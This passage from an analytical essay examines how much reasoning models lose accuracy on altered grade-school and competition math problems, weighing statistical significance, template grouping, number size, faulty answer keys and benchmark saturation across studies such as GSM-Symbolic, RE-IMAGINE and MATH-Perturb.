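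Only scores broken down by kind of perturbation could settle the question, and there seem to be none in English for o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ or any later reasoning model. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) gives such scores for models without reasoning training. The larger of these scored above 85% on most kinds of perturbation but did notably worse when a fact was missing. *GSM-Plus-BN* (Paul, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B and two open OpenAI reasoning models, but in Bengali, which adds its own difficulty.

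The Oracle team's GSM-Plus figures may also be off by a few tenths of a point. The team reports that o3 lost 5.06 points, and also that it lost 4.91% of its original accuracy. The percentage can't be smaller than the point loss unless the original accuracy was above 100%, so the two figures must come from different ways of averaging.

### Rewritten stories

For its own test sets, the Oracle team had language models write a new story for each problem while keeping its numbers and answer. For example, a plague that infects people became a rumor that spreads. All 14 model settings did worse on the rewritten GSM8K problems than on the originals, but the size of the loss depends heavily on how the team filtered the new problems. The team gave each one to three older models, including GPT-4o. If all three solved it, the team treated it as possibly too easy and kept it only if its wording was neither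 too close to the original nor too far from it.

| Model | No filter | Filter used for the main results | All problems removed that the three older models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 1.4 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.1, medium effort | 2.8 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The strictest version of the filter makes the gap more than four times as large for all three models. It selects harder problems and any problem whose wording misleads a careful reader, so the unfiltered column is the fairest measure of how a new story affects accuracy.

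Human reviewers checked every rewritten problem and rejected 3.9% of one GSM8K batch, but one of the team's published examples of difficult wording is still doubtful. In the easier version, Arjun has $1,100, keeps $11 in change, buys four packs of crackers at 25 cents each and spends the rest on pretzels at $1 each, so he buys 1,088 pretzels. In the harder version, Priya "spent $1100" on baskets at the same two prices, "ending up with 1% of her money as change". The intended answer is still 1,088, but if Priya spent $1,100, she bought 1,099 of the $1 baskets.

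For their main test, Kirtane and colleagues similarly rewrote 130 high-school competition problems, changing the story and the letter used for the unknown but keeping the numbers. These problems are well above grade-school level, but the best reasoning models lost almost no accuracy on the 520 variants. GPT-5 fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, a difference equal to one problem in 130, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.2 points. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, lost 2.1 points.

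Their main example is also faulty. In the original, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on 4*x* more dogs or if Nate gave *x* of his dogs to Denali, which makes *x* = 5. In the rewrite, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies, and Bob gives *y* signed copies to Alice. A signed copy doesn't add to her count of first editions, so on a literal reading the equation is (16 + 4*y*)/12 = 16/(12 − *y*), which gives *y* = 8. The answer key still lists 5. In a pilot test on a single problem, apparently this one, o1-mini's accuracy fell from 100% to 0% and o1-preview's from 100% to 60%. Kirtane and colleagues chose this style of rewrite for the full test partly because strong models did worst on it.

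### Average drops and individual flips

As GPT-4's results on GSM-Plus showed, the gap is a net figure and can hide changes in both directions. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 originals and one variant of each:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 900 | 50 |
| Original wrong | 40 | 10 |

It solves 950 originals and 940 variants, so the gap is 1.0 point. Yet its result changed on 90 problems, 50 for the worse and 40 for the better. A second model that failed on 10 variants of problems it had solved, and changed on nothing else, would have the same 1-point gap and be far more consistent. In general:

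perturbation gap = share of pairs that go from right to wrong − share that go from wrong to right

In Kutakh's study, Haiku 4.5 with step-by-step reasoning went from right to wrong on 18 of the 1,000 pairs and from wrong to right on 5. When it wrote a single program per problem, the figures were 31 and 14. The accuracy gaps are close, at 1.3 and 1.7 points, but the result changed almost twice as often when the model wrote programs.

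Each original has several variants, so the 1,000 pairs are not independent. One template, about a man buying corn and cannoli, appeared 11 times. Both code-writing methods failed on nine of those 11 variants, though they had solved the original nearly every time. That template could account for almost a third of the single-program method's changes from right to wrong.

A model's answer can also change from wrong to right because the rewrite made an ambiguous problem clearer. One GSM8K problem asks how much Watson earned in April, working five days a week with a weekly bonus, but doesn't say how many weeks to count. The Oracle team's rewrite specified four weeks, and models that had failed on the original then solved it. Answers can also change by chance, since a model that samples its words at random will sometimes give different answers to the same problem. Changed answers on variants therefore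 mean little without a count of how often answers change when the same problem is repeated.

*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) defines the flip rate as the share of all pairs in which a model's answer changes from right to wrong. It tested three non-reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 677 pairs. Replacing the names flipped 18% to 27% of answers, and rewriting a number in another format, such as "$5" as "5 dollars", flipped 40% to 63%. These rates are surprisingly high, given that rephrasing hurt models little in Li and colleagues' tests. Han and colleagues required the final answer to follow a set marker, so a few of the flips may be correct answers in the wrong format. There seem to be no separate flip rates for o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, because the Oracle team pooled the flips of all its models.

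### The larger losses in RE-IMAGINE

Xu and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, altered problems automatically instead of writing templates by hand. They started from GSM8K problems with existing Python solutions written by a language model. They kept a problem only if its program produced the right answer and used exactly the numbers in the text. To make a variant, they changed the program, ran it to get the new answer, and changed the problem's wording to match. One kind of variant has new numbers throughout, another has an added statement that doesn't affect the answer, and the remaining kinds change the conditions of the problem.

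Each model's prompt included eight worked examples. Most models solved about 95% of the original problems, and nearly all lost around 10 percentage points when the numbers changed. The added statements lowered scores much less, especially for larger models. Xu and colleagues describe o1-preview, the only reasoning model in the main comparison, as more robust than the rest, but they show individual scores only in a bar chart.

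The table sets these results beside the others.

| Source | Models | Altered problems | Worked examples | Baseline | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GSM-SEM* | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | GSM-Symbolic | None | 100 source problems | 0.9 to 5.2 |
| *GSM-SEM* | The same four | GSM-Plus without missing-fact variants | None | 100 source problems | 3.8 to 6.5 |
| *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* | Claude Haiku 4.5, probably without its reasoning mode | 1,000 from GSM-Symbolic | Eight | The original of each | 1.3 |
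| Kirtane and colleagues | 21 small open models, most with reasoning training | GSM-Symbolic | None | GSM8K test set, as described | −3.0 to 6.7 (average 2.4) |
| Kirtane and colleagues | Phi-4-reasoning, Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | P2 | None | GSM-Symbolic | −0.8 to 4.6 |
| Kirtane and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 520 rewritten high-school problems | None | 130 originals | −0.2 to 0.8 |
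| Xu and colleagues | 14 models, one a reasoning model | GSM8K problems with new numbers | Eight | Original GSM8K problems | About 10 for nearly all |

The age of the models can't fully explain the 10-point losses, although Xu and colleagues did test older and weaker models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GSM-Symbolic had also tested at least six of the same models in 2024. Compared with their scores on the source problems, Phi-3-medium lost 6.5 points, Phi-3.5-mini 5.9, Phi-3-mini 4.3 and o1-preview 3.3, while GPT-4o and Llama3-8b-instruct hardly changed. The way the two teams chose new numbers probably matters more than the age of the models.

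Mirzadeh and colleagues set a range for each number by hand and added conditions to keep the problem sensible. Xu and colleagues' program had looser rules, which required each new number and the new final answer to match the original in type (whole or decimal) and sign. Under those rules, Sam could have 5 apples, give away 9 and then buy 10. The answer, 6, is a positive whole number, but the story is impossible. Code that gave the right answer for the original numbers could also give a wrong one for the new numbers.

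Xu and colleagues checked a sample by hand and judged 3.33% of the problems with new numbers invalid, none of those with an added statement, and 5% to 6.67% of the other kinds. They report sampling 50 problems of each kind, though these percentages fit 60 better. If the models failed every invalid problem with new numbers, that would explain about a third of the 10-point loss. Awkward but valid numbers and memorized answers to the original problems may explain some of the rest. The newest models could also have memorized the GSM-Symbolic problems, which have been public since 2024, and this would make their loss on those problems look smaller. That is less likely with the problems from Xu and colleagues, which were newly generated.

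The mild effect of the added statements should be interpreted with similar care, because GPT-4o's score fell by 31.8 points when GSM-NoOp added irrelevant clauses. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o write each statement and then translate the finished problem back into Python. They kept the problem only if the new program still gave the right answer. This check removed mistakes, but it also removed any statement that had misled GPT-4o, so the remaining distractors were ones that at least one strong model had already ignored.

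## Whether drops of a few points exceed chance

Most of the reasoning models that lost accuracy on GSM-Symbolic lost between one and four points. The baseline is usually a model's score on the 100 source problems, so each problem is worth one point. o1-preview solved 96 of those problems and 92.7% of the variants, a gap of 3.3 points. If it had missed three more source problems, the gap would have been 0.3 points.

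### The precision of a score on 100 problems

A standard error estimates how far a score is likely to be from the one a model would get on an unlimited supply of similar problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing one with every test score. For problems marked right or wrong, the formula is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of problems solved and n is the number of problems. For o1-preview on the source problems, the formula gives √(0.96 × 0.04 / 100) = 0.0196, or about 2.0 points. For the 5,000 variants, it gives 0.4 points. The two errors combine as √(2.0² + 0.4²), which is still about 2.0. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 source problems, so testing more variants would barely reduce it.

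Dividing o1-preview's 3.3-point gap by its standard error gives a z-score of about 1.65. If there were no true gap, chance would produce a z-score at least that far from zero in either direction about 10% of the time, so the gap isn't statistically significant at the conventional 5% threshold, which requires a z-score beyond 1.96. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.6 to 7.2 points. So o1-preview may have no gap, or one nearly as large as the 7.9 points that Gemma2-9b-it lost.

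Using the full GSM8K test as the baseline doesn't help. The standard error of o1-preview's score on those 1,319 problems is only 0.6 points, but the 100 templates may happen to be easier or harder than the rest of the test, so the comparison still has an error of about 2 points.

### The spread across the 50 versions

Mirzadeh and colleagues call the variance in a model's scores across the 50 versions of GSM-Symbolic "unwarranted", but any solver that makes mistakes will show some variation. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov made this point in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024). If a model has the same chance p of solving each of 100 problems, its scores follow a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(100 × p × (1 − p)) points. At o1-preview's 92.7%, that is 2.6 points, which is more than the reported 1.82.

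All 25 models in the paper varied less than this formula predicts. For Gemma2-9b, it predicts a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and 50 scores with that deviation would typically span about 18 points. The model's best and worst scores were a little over 12 points apart.

The scores vary less than the binomial model predicts because templates differ in difficulty. A model that always solved 93 templates and always failed on the other seven would score 93% on every version, so its variance would be zero. o1-preview's variance is 3.3, about halfway between zero and the binomial figure of 6.8, which assumes that every problem has the same chance of failure.

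The spread therefore adds no evidence of fragility beyond the average score. It does show that o1-preview solved some templates in one version but not in another. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a solver with real understanding would not do this. They compare such a solver to a student who can answer all ten grade-school questions on a test and none of the ten high-school questions. The student scores 50% every time, so describing each answer as a coin toss would be misleading. By that standard, any spread is too much, although part of o1-preview's may come from its varying responses to identical prompts.

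The paper also treats the larger spread on problems with added clauses as a sign that pattern matching gets harder. Ivanova and colleagues answer that the spread must grow as accuracy, p, falls toward 50%, because p × (1 − p) is largest there. This explains only part of the increase. o1-mini's accuracy fell from 94.5% on GSM-Symbolic to 89.1% on P2, which would raise the spread predicted by the binomial formula from 2.3 to 3.1 points, but the reported spread rose from 1.6 to 3.6. Several other models also had P2 spreads above the binomial prediction. That should rarely happen with sets of 100 separate problems, so the P2 sets may have been smaller.

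### Two tests with opposite results

Ivanova and colleagues next tested whether each model's accuracy differed significantly between the source problems and GSM-Symbolic. They used Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions and allows for chance in both. They found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models, including o1-preview and o1-mini. Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2 did significantly worse on GSM-Symbolic, and Llama3-8b did significantly better.

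Two of those four results probably come from mistakes in the 2024 table. It gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version the same GSM-Symbolic score, 25.6%, with the same standard deviation, although they solved 50% and 33% of the source problems. The two Llama3-8b models also share a score and a standard deviation. When Długosz and colleagues re-ran the base models, Gemma-7b lost 0.3 points instead of 24.4, and Llama3-8b lost 7.6 points instead of gaining 13.6.

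Testing one model at a time can miss a small drop that many models share. Ivanova and colleagues therefore picked one model from each of seven families and ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size to check whether the drops outweigh the gains. The p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this extreme) was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. They call this weak evidence of a general drop. It is weaker still because all seven models were tested on the same 100 source problems, so any quirk in those problems would push every model in the same direction. On GSM-NoOp, by contrast, every model's drop was significant.

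Mirzadeh and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for GSM-Symbolic. Their one-sample t-test gives significant differences for every model except Llama3-8B and GPT-4o. The test compares the average of the 50 GSM-Symbolic scores with a fixed number, which for o1-preview is 96.0. It allows for chance only in the 50 scores, whose average has a standard error of 1.82 / √50 = 0.26 points. The 3.3-point gap is 12.8 times this standard error.

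Each original problem is only one of many possible versions of its template, and any single version may be a little easier or harder than average. A one-sample test ignores this variation because it treats a model's score on the original 100 problems as a fixed number. There is a case for doing so, since the score on the same problems never changes under greedy decoding, though this doesn't apply to the o1 models. But given enough new sets, the test would find that nearly any version differs significantly from the average, including most of the 50 GSM-Symbolic sets themselves.

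A fairer check treats the source problems as a 51st set. If the original wording makes no difference, a model's score on the source problems should differ from the average about as much as its scores on the other 50 sets do. The table applies all three tests to the published scores. Values above about 2 or below about -2 are statistically significant.

| Model | Gap (points) | One-sample t | Two-sample z | Source problems as a 51st set |
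|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 7.9 | 18.7 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| o1-preview | 3.3 | 12.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| o1-mini | −1.5 | −6.7 | −0.6 | −0.9 |

The two-sample value for o1-preview is below the 1.65 calculated earlier because the standard version of the test assumes the two accuracies are equal. It therefore uses the overall accuracy of 92.8% for both sets, which raises the standard error to 2.6 points.

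On the one-sample test, o1-mini did significantly better on problems it had less chance to memorize, which is hard to believe. The two-sample test errs in the other direction, missing Gemma2-9b-it's drop because it doesn't account for the templates that the originals and variants share. o1-preview's drop is not significant on either the two-sample test or the 51st-set check.

Mirzadeh and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the critique, and they concede that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. They say that they should have stated their own assumptions more clearly, but that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main argument.

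### Problems that share a template

Fifty variants of one template carry less information than 50 unrelated problems, because a model that misreads one variant will probably misread others. The MGSM test has a similar structure, with 250 math problems repeated in several languages for 2,500 questions in all. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error of a model's score rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

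Grouping also matters for Kutakh's results with Claude Haiku 4.5. If the pairs were independent, the single-program method's 31 changes from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right would be a significant drop, with a z-score of (31 − 14) / √(31 + 14) = 2.5. The corn and cannoli template may account for nine of the changes from right to wrong, and without those nine the z-score is 1.3. For step-by-step reasoning, with 18 and 5 changes, the z-score is 2.7 and the 95% interval for the gap is 0.4 to 2.2 points. That interval would include zero if grouping widened it as much as in Miller's example.

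Długosz and colleagues accounted for the grouping in their analysis. They re-ran 20 of the open models from the 2024 paper and fitted the regression Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id) to each model's answers separately. "Correct" is whether the model solved a problem, and "Variant" is whether the problem is an altered one. The term (1|Id) gives each template its own difficulty, so the regression estimates how much altering a problem changes the odds of a correct answer after adjusting for the template's difficulty.

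They used the bootstrap to measure the uncertainty of each estimate. They drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping each template's original problem and variants together, then refitted the regression. They did this 2,000 times. An effect counts as significant at the 5% level if fewer than 2.5% of the resampled estimates have the opposite sign. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which uses several paraphrases of each question, likewise resamples whole questions.

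Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants. In 20 tests at the 5% level, about one result would be significant by chance even if no model had a real gap. After a correction for the number of tests, only Phi-2's drop of 20.3 points remains significant.

The other models were not necessarily robust, because 100 templates are often too few to tell a real drop of several points from no drop. Nineteen of the 20 did worse on the variants, with an average loss of 5.3 points. Even Llama-3-8B-Instruct's loss of 7.1 points was not significant. Gemma-2-27b-it, the largest model, lost 2.4 points, but the 95% interval for the change in its odds of a correct answer runs from a fall of 86% to a rise of 81%.

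Długosz and colleagues did not test any o1 models, partly because of cost, or any models newer than those in the 2024 paper. The 2024 paper does not give results for individual templates either, so the only analyses available for o1-preview and o1-mini are calculations from average scores, like those above.

In *GSM-SEM*, the Oracle team measured the newer models' baseline accuracy on the same 100 source problems. If a model solves 97 of them, the standard error is about 1.7 points, although repeated attempts at each problem remove some of that noise. In five of the six reasoning-model settings, the gap was between 0.9 and 2.2 points, which chance could easily produce. GPT-5.1's gap at medium effort was 5.2 points, or about three standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

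### Larger numbers in the variants

A drop can also be real without being caused by memorized wording. The variants might contain larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the range "does not increase significantly". Długosz and colleagues checked this with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the share of numbers at or below each possible cut-off in the source problems and the variants. The variants do contain larger numbers. The largest difference between the shares was 12 percentage points, far more than chance would produce (p < 0.001).

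Ivanova and colleagues estimated how much this could lower accuracy on the toy problem from the paper, whose printed number ranges leave out the original values. They measured how often two models got simple additions right and used those rates to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in the problem right 82.1% of the time with the paper's ranges, and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original numbers. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole gap of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates cover a single template, and its ranges may be unusually wide.

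Długosz and colleagues also controlled for number size across the whole set. For each problem, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the text, so making one number ten times as large adds 1 to the total. The original toy problem contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, for a total of 5.1, and one of its variants contains 71, 47, 30 and 238, for a total of 7.4. They added this measure to the regressions for the eight models with significant drops. In the table, an odds ratio of 0.5 means altering a problem halves the odds of a correct answer, and 1 means no effect. The p-values are not corrected for multiple tests.

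| Model | Odds ratio | p | Odds ratio, controlling for number size | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | < 0.001 | 0.31 | < 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.013 | 0.59 | 0.239 |
| Gemma-2b | 0.42 | 0.030 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.43 | 0.024 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Mathstral-7B | 0.47 | 0.042 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.026 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.50 | 0.043 | 0.58 | 0.133 |
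| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.66 | 0.207 |

The drop is no longer significant for four of the eight models, and Długosz and colleagues conclude that larger numbers account for the significance in those cases. For Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the odds ratio moved a good part of the way toward 1. For Gemma-2b it rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, so larger numbers explain little of that model's drop, even though its p-value rose above 0.05.

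Phi-2's drop remained after the control, but arithmetic still seems to have caused it. When the model wrote a short Python program instead of working out the answer in words, it solved 63.0% of the source problems and 66.6% of the variants, so the largest gap in the study disappeared. The control may not have accounted for this because it counts only whole numbers in the problem text and does not measure the difficulty of the calculations.

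### Arithmetic slips and faulty methods

Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic failures should not count as reasoning errors, but larger numbers may also lead a model to choose the wrong steps. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with GSM-Ranges. They took 100 GSM8K problems that have only one- and two-digit whole numbers and need no division, and replaced the numbers at six levels of size without changing the method of solution. Level 1 keeps the number of digits the same, level 2 uses numbers from 100 to 1,000, and level 6 uses 1 million to 10 million. At level 6, a dance teacher who gave 5 classes every weekday in the original problem gives 3,124,213.

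When a model answered incorrectly, GPT-4o was told to translate the model's working into a Python program, keeping any faulty logic but fixing miscopied numbers. If the program produced the right answer, the model had only made a slip in arithmetic or copying; otherwise, its method was wrong. Shrestha and colleagues checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197. The table shows the percentage of problems with each kind of error.

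| Model | Faulty method: originals | Level 1 | Level 6 | Slip: originals | Level 1 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 24.3 | 38.5 | 3 | 3.6 | 37.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 29 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 12 | 9.3 | 42.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the smaller models, larger numbers led to faulty methods as well as slips. Controlling for number size may therefore remove some of the fragility that GSM-Symbolic was meant to detect. The effect begins well before the numbers reach the millions: at level 2, faulty methods were 1.4 to 6.6 points more common than at level 1 in all nine models without reasoning training. Even so, the models usually could find the right method. With 48 attempts per problem, four of the smaller models found it at least once about as often at level 6 as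 at level 1. GPT-4o's additional errors at level 6 were almost all slips.

o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, shows no trend of either kind, but Shrestha and colleagues gave it only 100 problems per level instead of 5,000. Over all six levels it made 33 errors on 600 variants, or 5.5%, after 5 errors on the 100 originals. The gap is half a point, with a 95% interval of roughly −4 to 5.

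Responses from o3-mini did get longer, averaging 253 tokens on the originals, 288 at level 1 and 580 at level 6. Longer numbers and harder arithmetic could explain the growth at the higher levels, but not the extra 35 tokens at level 1, where the numbers have as many digits as in the originals. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that o3-mini may have needed less reasoning on the originals because those problems were in its training data. If so, contamination can affect how much reasoning a model does without showing up in the perturbation gap.

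### What would show that the gap has closed

Failing to find a significant drop is weak evidence that there is none. If o1-preview's true gap were 3 points, a test based on 100 source problems would detect it only a little over a third of the time. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends that researchers who want to claim two things perform equally well decide before the experiment on the largest difference they would still call "the same". They may claim equivalence only if the entire 95% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

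A difference can be statistically significant yet small enough to count as equivalence. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on English and Korean versions of the same kinds of puzzle, using an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four of the 12 models analyzed had detectable differences between the languages, but none exceeded 4.8 points, so all four passed as equivalent. In a large enough test of template variants, a reasoning model could likewise have a statistically significant gap that is too small to matter.

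Choosing a margin takes judgment, and a wide one makes it easy to claim that the gap has closed. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which studies what models can report about their own computation, avoids the choice by reporting the narrowest margin its data support. With the 51st-set method, that margin is 6.3 points either way for o1-preview on GSM-Symbolic. For GPT-4o it is 3.2 points, even though the measured gap is only 0.1 points.

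Only a loss of accuracy would count against a model, so it may be enough to rule out a large drop. o1-mini comes closest, with a 95% interval for its drop that extends up to 1.6 points by the 51st-set method and 3.5 by the two-sample method. Its measured drop may be small partly because its baseline was low by chance. It scored 93.0% on the 100 source problems, 2.1 points below its score on the full GSM8K test.

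A narrower margin requires more source problems. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates how many questions it takes to show that a compressed model matches the original to within 2 points. The number depends less on difficulty than on how often the two models' results differ. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, needs 2,164 questions because results differ on 14% of them, while GPQA, a harder set of science questions, needs 749 because results differ on 4.8%.

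These figures roughly fit a standard formula: the number of questions needed is 6.2 times the share of differing results, divided by the square of the margin. In Kutakh's step-by-step test, results differed on 2.3% of pairs. If every pair came from a different source problem and the true gap was zero, a margin of 2 points would require about 360 pairs and a margin of 1 point about 1,400. GSM-Symbolic has 100 templates. The full GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so even turning every problem into a template with one variant would support a margin of only about 1 point.

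## What a near-zero drop on easy problems can show

If grade-school problems are easy enough for a model, it can get noticeably worse at them and still solve nearly all of them. Even a test large enough to prove that the model loses less than a point on altered problems may therefore not rule out a noticeable decline. Most recent drops on changed names and numbers are only a point or two, so their meaning depends on how easy the problems were.

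A test is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it hardly separates them. A model that solves 98% of the problems can gain only 2 points, but its score can still fall a long way. o1-mini solved 94.5% of GSM-Symbolic and lost 28.5 points when Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant clauses. The saturation objection is that the same loss of skill lowers scores far less on easy problems than on hard ones, not that high scores can't fall far.

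### The same loss at different levels of difficulty

Test designers often put skill and difficulty on a single scale, the log-odds of a correct answer:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the chance of solving a problem. The log-odds are 0 when p is 50%, 0.41 when it is 60% and 3.89 when it is 98%. Suppose an alteration lowers a model's log-odds by 0.5 on every problem, which cuts its odds of a correct answer by 39%. If p starts at 98%, the log-odds fall from 3.89 to 3.39, so p falls to 96.7%. The table shows the same shift from other starting points.

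| Accuracy on the originals | Accuracy after a shift of 0.5 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96.7% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 84.5% | 5.5 |
| 80% | 70.8% | 9.2 |
| 60% | 47.6% | 12.4 |

The same loss in log-odds produces a gap almost ten times as large at 60% as at 98%, so a small gap near the top of the scale can reflect a substantial loss. A fall from 97% to 95% is a loss of 0.53 in log-odds, which would lower a score of 60% to about 47%. The reasoning models that the Oracle team tested on GSM-Symbolic typically show gaps of around 2 points.

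A near-zero drop on easy problems rules out failures as severe as those of 2024, but not moderate ones, which saturation can hide. Irrelevant clauses lowered o1-mini's log-odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. The same shift would take a model from 98% accuracy to about 85%, a drop too large to miss.

The calculation also assumes that all the problems are equally difficult and that difficulty causes every failure. But faulty problems cause some of the last few failures on GSM8K.

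### Faulty problems and genuine errors

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tried to separate the two kinds of failure. They cleaned samples from 15 older tests to produce what they call platinum benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. For GSM8K, they gave 300 problems to several leading models and inspected by hand every problem on which at least one model disagreed with the answer key. They corrected the key if only the answer was wrong, and removed the problem if it was contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One removed problem begins with ten stalls of cows and then divides new cows among "the twenty stalls".

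The paper's text puts the flawed share of GSM8K at about 5%, but its table lists 26 removed problems and one corrected answer, which is 9% of the sample. Both figures are well above the 2% that Cobbe and colleagues gave as an upper limit for serious errors, perhaps because mild ambiguity now counts as a flaw. The true share could be higher still, because the reviewers would have missed any faulty problem on which every model matched the answer key. On the other hand, they looked only at problems that at least one model had missed, which may have made them quicker to judge a problem flawed.

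Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini each missed one of the 274 remaining problems, while o1, o1-preview and o1-mini each missed two. Google's Gemini Thinking missed four. These are genuine failures on elementary problems, but the error counts don't clearly distinguish reasoning models from other models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has no training in long reasoning, also missed only two.

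Cleaning the test makes the saturation problem worse. DeepSeek-R1 made one error on 274 problems, a score of 99.6%. A drop of 0.5 in log-odds would lower that score to 99.4% and raise the expected number of errors from 1 to about 1.6, a change that no test of this size could detect.

A fault that appears in both an original problem and its variants, as in Kutakh's flower-bed problem, has little effect on the perturbation gap. But if a rewrite happens to fix the fault, the points gained on the variants can hide a real loss on other problems.

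Faulty problems can also create an apparent gap. The 24 models that Vendrow and colleagues tested averaged 10.1 errors on the original 300 problems and 5.2 on the cleaned set. The average model missed only about five of the 27 flawed problems and matched the answer key on the other 22 or so. It may have inferred the intended meaning or seen the answers in training. Those 22 problems make up 7.4% of the test. If new numbers or wording led the model to a different but equally fair reading of a third of them, its score would drop by about 2.5 points without any failure of reasoning. That drop is larger than most of the gaps for recent reasoning models.

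### Competition problems with more headroom

Testing models on harder problems can avoid the ceiling. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from 279 problems in the hardest category of MATH, a set of American high-school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two variants of each. The simple variant, usually a change of numbers, can be solved by the original method. The hard variant changes the text as little as possible, but the original method no longer works and the solution requires more advanced mathematics. Both variants have new answers, so a model can't succeed by repeating a memorized one.

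The table shows the percentage of problems solved and the drop from the original problems in log-odds. The top three models are reasoning models.

| Model | Originals | Simple variants | Hard variants | Log-odds lost, simple | Log-odds lost, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
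| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2 | 82.8 | 67.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The results for simple variants count against the saturation objection. o1-preview started 12 points below a perfect score and lost nothing. Gemini 2.0 Flash started at about the same level and lost 5.4 points, so a drop from that level would have been visible. Sampling error is a few points either way for each model, but none of the three reasoning models shows a clear drop.

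On the hard variants, the reasoning models lost 14 to 16 percentage points, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 26 to 28. That advantage disappears on the log-odds scale, where o1-mini's loss is the largest of the six models. The reasoning models kept higher scores because they started with higher scores. The often-quoted drop of 16.49 points for o1-mini uses the simple variants as its baseline. Its drop from the original problems is 15.8 points.

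A lower score on the hard variants doesn't prove fragility, since these problems require more advanced mathematics and a capable student would lose points too. Huang and colleagues therefore examined 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% to memorized methods, though the percentage is rough because the sample is small. In one original problem, the task is to find every integer that satisfies an equation. The variant has a harder equation, and the task is to find only the smallest solution. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini found both solutions, 10 and 13, and gave the pair as its answer. It had done the harder mathematics correctly but answered the original question, so the problem's difficulty doesn't explain the mistake.

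MATH itself now leaves little room for scores to improve. On a 500-problem selection covering all levels of difficulty, Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 96.4%, GPT-5 at 96.0% and o3 at 94.6%. Tests of newer models need even harder problems.

### University-level problems

The Putnam competition, an annual contest for university students in North America, supplies such problems. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) collected 1,051 problems from the 1938 to 2024 contests and made five variants of each. Four variants change only the names of the variables and other symbols, using names that are descriptive, unrelated to the problem, misleading or gibberish. In a problem about the shape of a buoy, for example, a radius and a height become "monument" and "daybreak". The fifth, called a kernel rewrite, changes the setting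 and the answer but is meant to preserve the overall plan of the solution.

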